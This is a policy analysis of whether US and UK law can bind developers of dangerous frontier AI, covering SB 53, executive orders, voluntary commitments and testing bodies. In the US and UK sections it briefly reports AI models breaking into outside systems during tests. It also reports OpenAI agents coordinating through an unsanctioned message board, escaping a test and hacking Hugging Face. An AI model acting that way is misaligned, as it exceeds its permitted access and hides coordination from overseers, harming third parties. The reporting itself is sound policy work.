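# Legal options for binding prohibitions on dangerous frontier AI systems in the United States and United Kingdom

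## What makes a rule against an AI system binding

A binding prohibition is a legal rule that forbids stated conduct, applies to identified persons and carries a penalty or court order for anyone who breaks it. The United States and the United Kingdom both have such rules for medicines, aircraft and explosives. The position is much less clear for the most capable AI systems. Congress has passed no general statute on their safety. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK has no legislative framework for it either. Both countries have promises from companies and older legal powers that Congress and Parliament created for other purposes. Some US states have added disclosure duties.

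### Frontier models, and four things a developer can do with one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, therefore calls the term "a moving relative benchmark". Legislators, however, need a line that companies can check themselves against, and most have chosen the amount of computing used in training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counts later fine-tuning towards the total, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

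The European Union sets its main threshold ten times lower than California's, at 10²⁵. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models exceeded California's threshold and about fifteen more fell between the two, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS. By that estimate, the EU threshold covered about six times as many models as California's.

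A developer trains a model by running very large amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A rule against training applies before there is a finished model to test, so it has to rely on a proxy for what the model will be able to do, such as planned computing power.

Once training ends, the developer can use the model inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments. This is called internal deployment, and the public may not know about it. SB 53 does not forbid internal deployment, but it requires large developers to send a state office summaries of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from it, by default every three months.

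In a hosted release, outsiders can use the model while its weights stay on servers the developer controls. The developer can later withdraw the model, or a government can order the developer to do so. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines, and no order will bring the copies back. Any rule against publishing weights therefore has to take effect before publication.

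A statute can blur the difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights. SB 53, for example, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which covers both. This does little harm in a disclosure law. But if a law let an official halt "deployment" under the same definition, the official could not fully use that power, at least for models whose weights were already public.

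### Five tests

Whether a rule binds a developer depends on five things.

1. A defined act. The rule states what a person must not do, clearly enough for that person to tell in advance whether a planned step would break it.
2. An identified person bound. This is usually the developer, but it could be a cloud company or an auditor. It also has to be someone the country's courts can reach, which is a real difficulty for the UK, since American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models.
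3. Legal authority. Whoever made the rule had the constitutional or statutory power to make it.
4. A sanction. A breach exposes the person to a fine, an injunction, the loss of a licence or a criminal conviction, and some public body has the job of pursuing it.
5. Review by a court. A judge can decide whether the person broke the rule and whether the official who applied it acted lawfully.

Compliance does not make a government request binding. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners because the US government asked it to, according to the Center for American Progress. A company could refuse a similar request without breaking the law.

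SB 53 passes all five tests, so it is binding, but it does not prohibit dangerous models. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a court decides the case. However, the statute sets no level of risk above which a developer must withhold a model. A company that published a weak framework, followed it and reported honestly could release a dangerous model without breaching the statute. The maximum penalty per violation is also small for these firms, at 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which the heaviest duties begin.

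A company's promise is not binding if the company can change it. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it later described as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund trace the policy's changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy always had an escape clause, and Anthropic broadened it in the second version so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent ones. The third version, issued on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise.

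The promise named an act and a person. But Anthropic judged what counted as acceptable risk, and it conceded when it made the change that its preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". No law backed the policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a "voluntary framework". Breaking the promise would have damaged the company's reputation somewhat and might have drawn a regulator's attention, but the promise carried no penalty of its own and gave courts nothing to enforce. Anthropic could also withdraw it without anyone's permission. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

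None of this shows that Anthropic acted in bad faith. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, thought it more honest for the company to drop a promise than to keep one it would not follow, and they note that it left its existing safeguards in place.

A legislature can make such a promise partly binding, as California did by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. This requirement is limited because a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for its statutory duties.

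### Forms a prohibition can take

The simplest form of prohibition is a flat ban. It forbids everyone from doing something and lets no official make exceptions, so nearly all the difficulty is in defining what is banned. Proposals to outlaw artificial superintelligence are flat bans. "Superintelligence" usually means a system that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every intellectual field, but the bills that would ban it define it more broadly, as roughly any system that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks.

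Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority approves it, and the developer has to make the case for approval. According to CSIS, OpenAI publicly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023. The White House has since moved away from the idea, at least on paper. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration built a licensing system anyway, out of informal approvals and the threat of export controls. Under the five tests, that system would fall short of licensing in law, since no published rule specifies what a developer must obtain or from whom.

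Under a stop order, by contrast, the developer may proceed until an official with the necessary power orders it to pause training, restrict a model or withdraw it. This puts little burden on careful developers, but the official has to learn of the danger in time. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps, including the UK's lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment and its lack of any statutory right of access to models. Without that right of access, a power to restrict or halt deployment would be less effective. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models with developers' consent and is not a regulator.

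A legislature can also impose a duty not to release a model above a stated level of risk. The developer judges the risk first, and a regulator or court reviews that judgement afterwards. California came close to enacting such a duty in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have barred developers from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Judges already decide what is unreasonable for car makers and surgeons, but they would have had little settled practice in AI development to compare a developer's conduct with.

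SB 1047 would have applied to operators of computing clusters as well as developers. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill would have required those operators to be able to shut down resources being used to train an advanced model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and CSIS found no shutdown provision in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

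### Where binding rules come from in the United States

An Act of Congress is the firmest source of a binding rule. Congress can write a prohibition itself, or set the outline and empower a federal agency to supply the detail. A valid agency regulation binds companies as a statute does, but the agency cannot go further than Congress has allowed.

Issuing a federal regulation takes time. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes the ordinary procedure. The agency publishes a proposal, typically takes comments for at least 30 days, responds to them and publishes a final rule, which in most cases cannot take effect for another 30 days. Agencies may skip these steps for military and foreign affairs functions, or where following them would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. They may also skip them for guidance,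 but guidance does not bind companies as a regulation does. A court can set a regulation aside if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, infringed a constitutional right or ignored the required procedure.

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. It has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). The president can therefore tell the Commerce Department to use an export statute against a particular model, but cannot create a general offence of training such a model.

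The standard authority on the limits of presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Trump repealed President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.

States can also legislate, and have done more than Congress. California and New York have enacted frontier AI statutes, and Illinois has approved one. The weakness of state laws is that federal law can pre-empt, or displace, them. The California Legislature allowed for this in SB 53, which does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

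### Where binding rules come from in the United Kingdom

An Act of Parliament is the highest form of law in the UK. British courts interpret Acts and decide whether someone has broken them, but they cannot strike down an Act the way American courts can strike down an Act of Congress.

Most general public law in the UK is secondary legislation, which ministers make under a power in a "parent" Act. *Delegated Legislation*, a guide by the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, describes how few obstacles ministers face once they have such a power. Parliament can almost never amend these instruments, and it rejected only 16 between 1950 and June 2022. For urgent matters, some Acts let a minister make the law first and seek approval afterwards, usually within 28 or 40 days. Courts can quash an instrument that goes beyond the parent Act. A minister could thus forbid something within days, but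 only if an Act already grants the power to do so.

A ministerial direction, the nearest British equivalent of a stop order, is an order from a minister to a particular person or company. It binds only if an Act gives the minister power to issue it to that recipient for that purpose.

Policy documents such as white papers and the King's Speech set out what the government intends, but they bind nobody. The monarch reads the King's Speech at the opening of Parliament, but the government writes it, as the Institute for Government notes. In July 2024, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developing the most powerful AI models. The published text names a bill in brackets after many of its promises, but not after this one. More than two years later, the Commons committee reported that there was still no framework.

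### Four views on what to do

Some people would rely on company commitments and disclosure duties because they think the science of testing models is too immature to support fixed legal limits. Others would use existing government powers, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it applied export controls to two Anthropic models. A third group wants legislatures to give officials a new power to halt a dangerous model, subject to court review. A fourth wants the law to ban a whole class of systems, above all superintelligence, before anyone builds one.

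## What United States federal documents say about frontier risk

Only one White House document on frontier AI since 2023 required developers to do anything, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The others either instruct federal officials or record what companies have agreed to. This is fairly easy to check by looking at who has to obey each "shall", because in American legal drafting "shall" creates a duty, unlike "should".

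| Document | Frontier risks named | Who acts, and how firmly | Legal authority cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Weapons, hacking, models copying themselves | Companies "commit" | None |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked) | Weapons, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Commerce "shall require" reports from developers | Defense Production Act |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | None | Officials "shall" review earlier rules | President's general authority |
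| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Cyberattack, weapons | Recommendations to agencies | None |
| Order on state AI laws, December 2025 | None | Officials "shall" challenge state laws | President's general authority |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Cyber capability | Officials "shall" design a review; developers may join | President's general authority |
| Voluntary framework, August 2026 | Unpublished | Developers may join | Unpublished |
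| White House accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking | Companies "should" | None |

### Promises and reports under President Biden

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, partly with outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. The promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, made similar promises that September, as The Verge reported in *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

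The companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulation on the same issues replaced them. Congress has not passed any such regulation. In 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* still listed the commitments among the existing "building blocks" of a federal safety regime.

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later used in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights against theft, and the results of tests in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also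 had to report it.

The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, describes these as testing and reporting requirements. Like SB 53, they set no level of risk at which a company had to stop. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

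### The turn to deregulation in 2025

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim, and produce an action plan.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House issued in July 2025, is mostly about cutting regulation and building data centres. It also says that the most powerful systems may create new national security risks, in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It recommends that the government evaluate frontier models in partnership with the companies that make them. The plan makes recommendations to agencies and has no legal force of its own.

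The plan's firmest measure on catastrophic risk is a recommendation that the government require federally funded research institutions, as a condition of their grants, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The requirement would apply to laboratories that might make a pathogen, but not to AI developers whose models might help design one.

The December 2025 order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) was meant to fix a patchwork of fifty state regulatory regimes. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of the most burdensome laws. It also put some federal broadband money at risk for states with laws on that list, and asked White House advisers to draft a bill that would pre-empt state laws.

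An executive order cannot pre-empt a state law by itself, so the December order relied on lawsuits, grant money and a request to Congress. By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a suit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress proposed to pre-empt some state AI laws temporarily, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Because the Colorado case concerns discrimination, it may have little bearing on frontier statutes such as SB 53. Still, the order works against a binding prohibition because it threatens state rules without putting a federal rule in their place.

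### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal body that tests frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025.

In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with developers that allow the government to evaluate models before public release and again afterwards, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI is part of NIST, which is not a regulator, and it has no power to require developers to submit a model or to delay its release. If its testers found something alarming, they could tell the developer and other parts of government, but the developer could still release the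 model. The UK's AISI is in much the same position.

### The June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the most detailed federal document now in force on frontier models. It is dated 2 June 2026. The Center for American Progress traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities.

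The White House had first shelved a draft in May. Under that draft the government could have had a model for up to 90 days before its release to other partners, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm. The signed order settled on 30. It gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review that works like this:

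1. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold on it. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would count.
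3. If the model does count, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the developer plans to pass it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order caps the government's early access to a model at 30 days and sets no minimum, so a developer who offered an afternoon's access would comply. The period ends when trusted partners are due to get the model, which could be well before the public does. Press accounts often omit these details and describe the provision as a 30-day review before public release. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the government finds a model too dangerous to release, and it gives officials no power to extend the 30 days, ask for changes or refuse release.

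The review is also narrow because its benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model even if it were very good at designing pathogens or evaded human control, a risk that Executive Order 14110 had named. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country's lead in AI.

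Every "shall" in the review section applies to officials, except the one in its disclaimer. Developers "would be able to" take part but are not required to. CAISI does not appear by name. The Commerce Secretary has a consulting role, through the director of NIST. BGR notes that the May draft did not give the Secretary this role.

#### The licensing disclaimer

Before the May draft, some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines. The order's review section contains a clause that begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" and then lists mandatory licensing, preclearance and permitting. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as the legal basis for requiring a licence, though the clause does not stop them from requiring one under some other law. *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, in Tech Policy Press,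 goes a little too far in reading both the draft and the signed order as explicitly forbidding the FDA approach.

Section 5 also provides that the order does not "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that the law already gives to any department. The Commerce Department therefore did not contradict the text of the order when it used export controls against two Anthropic models about ten days after the order.

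Developers could not rely on the disclaimer in court either, because the order, like most modern executive orders, ends by stating that it creates no right enforceable against the United States. A company facing a disguised licensing scheme would instead have to argue that the agency had exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution.

### The August 2026 framework

The White House announced that the departments had met their deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had no plans to publish the framework and would share it only with selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House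 won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Most of what outsiders know comes from a closed meeting at the White House on 4 August. One of the fuller accounts is 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. More than ten companies attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. They were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so it is doubtful that the framework is final. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work jointly.

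Two people who attended told reporters that the government would not, for now, ask to test open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption. The June order does not call for it and covers "AI models" without distinction. The exemption is an odd gap in a safety measure, because nobody can recall published weights if a problem turns up late. However, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models widen competition and help defenders. The exempt models may also be well below the frontier.

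*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints from smaller AI labs. Because of the secrecy, a lab outside the selected group cannot find out how the government would treat its next model. Before the meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what criteria it was using, and called for public rules set by legislation.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement a system of "soft compliance". In her view, companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model is a national security risk. That seems a fair description of the pressure on companies after the events of June, but the pressure comes from other powers that the government might use. As far as outsiders can tell, the framework itself contains no penalty.

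### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), a separate internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

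This is broader in substance than the June order. It covers biological and chemical threats, hacking by people, and models that break into systems on their own, which had happened to three of the signatories. It also applies during training, whereas the June review is tied to when a model leaves the company.

The accord adds nothing to the law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, even if the company's own auditor thinks a model is unsafe. The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser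 David Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility.

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and asked Congress to put the new term into law. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). If Congress adopted the new usage, a bill to ban "superintelligence" would need careful wording to avoid banning AI in general.

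### Where an agency could build a duty

Reporting is the easiest duty to restore. Executive Order 14110 based its reporting requirement on an existing statute, and a president who interpreted that statute the same way could issue a similar order at any time. Reporting would not prohibit anything, but officials need to know about a training run before they can stop it.

The NSA's designation of a "covered frontier model" has no legal consequence today. The Commerce Department could change that by using the designation to decide which models need an export licence. A general rule would be difficult to follow because the threshold is classified, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether it is about to cross it. An order to one named company would avoid this problem.

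The June order also tells CISA to issue Binding Operational Directives, which are compulsory only for civilian federal agencies. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security used one to make agencies remove Kaspersky's antivirus software. A similar directive could probably keep an unreviewed model off federal systems if the model threatened their security. The developer would lose a large customer but could still sell to everyone else.

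Criminal law already binds developers, and the order tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But criminal law is hard to apply to the incidents of 2026, in which models reached outside systems during tests. The main federal hacking offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove if nobody at the company had planned the break-in.

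The accord provides less basis for enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it might pursue a signatory that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor, but one that openly dropped its auditor would be much harder to pursue.

These documents identify no statute that would let officials require testing of every frontier model, keep a model from American users until it passed, or prohibit a training run. A general rule of that kind would need an act of Congress and tests good enough to support it. OpenAI has proposed federal duties that include evaluations for severe risks, outside audits and a condition on government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence", and that its most important requirements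 have prerequisites OpenAI did not state.

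## What United Kingdom documents say about frontier risk

None of the British government's policy documents since 2023 requires a company to test, withhold or withdraw a frontier model. Ministers' warnings have grown stronger, but their proposed requirements for developers have not. Labour promised "binding regulation" in 2024, but by November 2026 a Labour prime minister was asking companies to be transparent.

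| Document | Frontier risk named | Operative words | Who is to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, March 2023 | Existential risk, in passing | Ministers "expect" regulators to apply principles | Existing regulators |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cyber, biotechnology, loss of control | Governments "resolve" to work together | Governments |
| Consultation response, February 2024 | Misuse, loss of control | Ministers "would consider" binding measures | Ministers |
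| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "Severe risks" | Companies "commit not to" develop or deploy | Signatory companies |
| Labour manifesto, June 2024 | None specified | "Binding regulation" | A future government |
| King's Speech, July 2024 | None | Government will "seek to establish" legislation | Ministers |
| King's Speech, May 2026 | None | None on AI | Nobody |
| Narayan's letter, September 2026 | "Risks presented by advanced AI" | Interventions "under consideration" | Ministers |
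| Burnham's statement, November 2026 | AI that improves itself beyond human control | Companies "asked" to be transparent | Governments and companies |

### From the white paper to Seoul

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023. The white paper set out five principles, including safety and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The medicines regulator, for example, would oversee medical AI, and the financial regulators AI in banks. The principles had no statutory force. Ministers expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have regard to them, but that duty would not have applied to developers. The white paper also judged it premature to regulate general-purpose models specifically.

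Ministers describe the UK's approach as regulating AI "at the point of use", and it has continued since the government that adopted it left office. It applies once an organisation such as a hospital or a bank uses a model. Developers train models, use them internally and publish their weights before that point, when a sector regulator usually has nobody to supervise.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union at a summit in England in November 2023. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the difficulty of keeping such models under control. The declaration gives frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages them to be open about how they measure and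 reduce the risks. It is a political statement and creates no duty in UK law.

A smaller group of governments and companies agreed at the same summit that governments should help to test new models before release. This agreement was the basis for AISI's work. But in 2024, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models for these tests. The committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused, which was about the only penalty available.

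In February 2024, responding to the consultation on its white paper, the Sunak government accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once the risks were better understood. Ministers would consider binding measures on the developers of the most capable systems if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and a targeted remedy was available. They would legislate only if they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. No later government document states so precisely what would justify a law.

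The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came three months later. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul, with sixteen companies signed up, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each company undertook to:

1. assess the risks of its models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced;
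3. explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one;
4. publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

The undertakings on thresholds end with a promise that closely resembles a prohibition. The companies commit, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The promise covers training as well as release, and few statutes cover both.

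The promise meets only the first two of the five tests for a binding rule, and it meets the first only weakly, because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. No law requires companies to keep the promise, and the same is true of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic dropped the similar promise in that policy in February 2026, no British official had any legal power to object.

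The commitments also may not give the UK access to unpublished information, even though it helped write them. Companies that cannot publish information should still share the details with trusted bodies, "including their respective home governments". For most signatories, that is not the UK government. An American developer that showed its new model to CAISI but not to AISI would probably comply.

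### The promise of a law

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but did not specify what those companies would have to do. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, quotes the pledge and urges the party to keep it.

Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had been more specific that February. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* reports that he proposed a statutory code requiring companies to tell the government if they planned to build a system above a certain level of capability, carry out safety tests under independent oversight, and share the results. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Yet his proposed code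 did not include a power to stop a model that did badly in the tests.

The government retreated a little in its first King's Speech, promising only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Bird & Bird pointed out that the background briefing notes did not indicate what the legislation would contain.

Officials prepared a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to submit them to AISI for testing before release, making a voluntary arrangement a legal duty. Ministers postponed it repeatedly, and in September 2026 the press reported that it had lapsed. The government never published the draft, so its compute or capability threshold and its penalties are unknown. As publicly described, the bill would not have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model that it had submitted on time, but it would have given AISI a right to see each model before release.

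While the bill was pending, ministers' answers in Parliament kept to the older policy of regulating AI at the point of use. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. The minister replied that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In April 2026 another MP asked about compulsory independent assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. The minister answered that point-of-use regulation was right for "the vast majority" of systems (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Both answers allow for an exception, and frontier models are the obvious candidate, but neither minister proposed one.

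The second King's Speech of this Parliament, on 13 May 2026, no longer mentioned artificial intelligence. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists 37 bills and draft bills, none of which is an AI bill. The nearest is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services from attack. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the omission notable.

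### The Burnham government

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister later in 2026 and gave the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about an incident in July. Several OpenAI agents, communicating through an unsanctioned message board, had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked what companies had to report after such an incident, and whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" or the government was considering new statutory requirements.

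This was close to the test that the Sunak government had set itself in 2024. Onwurah requested a reply by 18 September and intended to publish it, but no reply appears to have been published. Narayan did write to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 23 September, after its chair, Liam Byrne, had asked about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) denied having written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject the week before, and enclosed his article in The Times as a statement of the government's approach. The letter itself commits the government to "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which rules nothing out and is compatible with never legislating.

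Other statements that month were more definite. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government declined to support a backbench bill to ban superintelligence but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. The government also rejected a legal "kill switch" for dangerous models, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people elsewhere could still use it or build another, according to a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). On 28 September Narayan told Fortune that the risks had grown and that countries needed to build up their defences, according to *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026).

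Narayan suggested at the Labour Party conference that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his reasoning that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law makes it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

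The copyright argument is weak. Breese reports that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer may lawfully train on material that it owns or has licensed. One that copies other material without permission risks a civil claim from the owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Copyright law also applies regardless of how dangerous the resulting model is, so it would not stop a developer that could afford the licences. It has also done little to restrain developers who train abroad. Getty Images dropped its training claim against the British company Stability AI because it accepted that there was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK.

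Burnham stated his own position most clearly on 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He told MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that nobody could fully understand or be sure of controlling. He had asked AISI to publish that day a letter briefing him on the risks. In it, AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

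The prime minister followed this warning with a mostly diplomatic response. Burnham wants the G20, which the UK will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards. At home, Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier models, cyber defence and protecting public services. He asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, objected that "principles are not laws".

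A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC why Britain would not pass a law to slow frontier AI. He said such a law would be "counterproductive" if it meant losing access to the best models, and that, because the leading models come first from the United States and then from China, this was "not something any one country could pass a law for". *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the interview at some length, and *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports it.

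Ministers make two arguments, which apply to different laws. The first, that a British law would be futile, is strong against a law meant to stop a model from being built, since Parliament has little practical control over a training run in Texas. It is much weaker against a rule that nobody may sell a model in the UK until AISI has tested it, because a company that refused testing would lose British customers. The second argument, about losing access, does apply to such a rule, but it depends on a prediction about what developers would do. Reynolds described this loss as a risk and gave no evidence of how likely it was.

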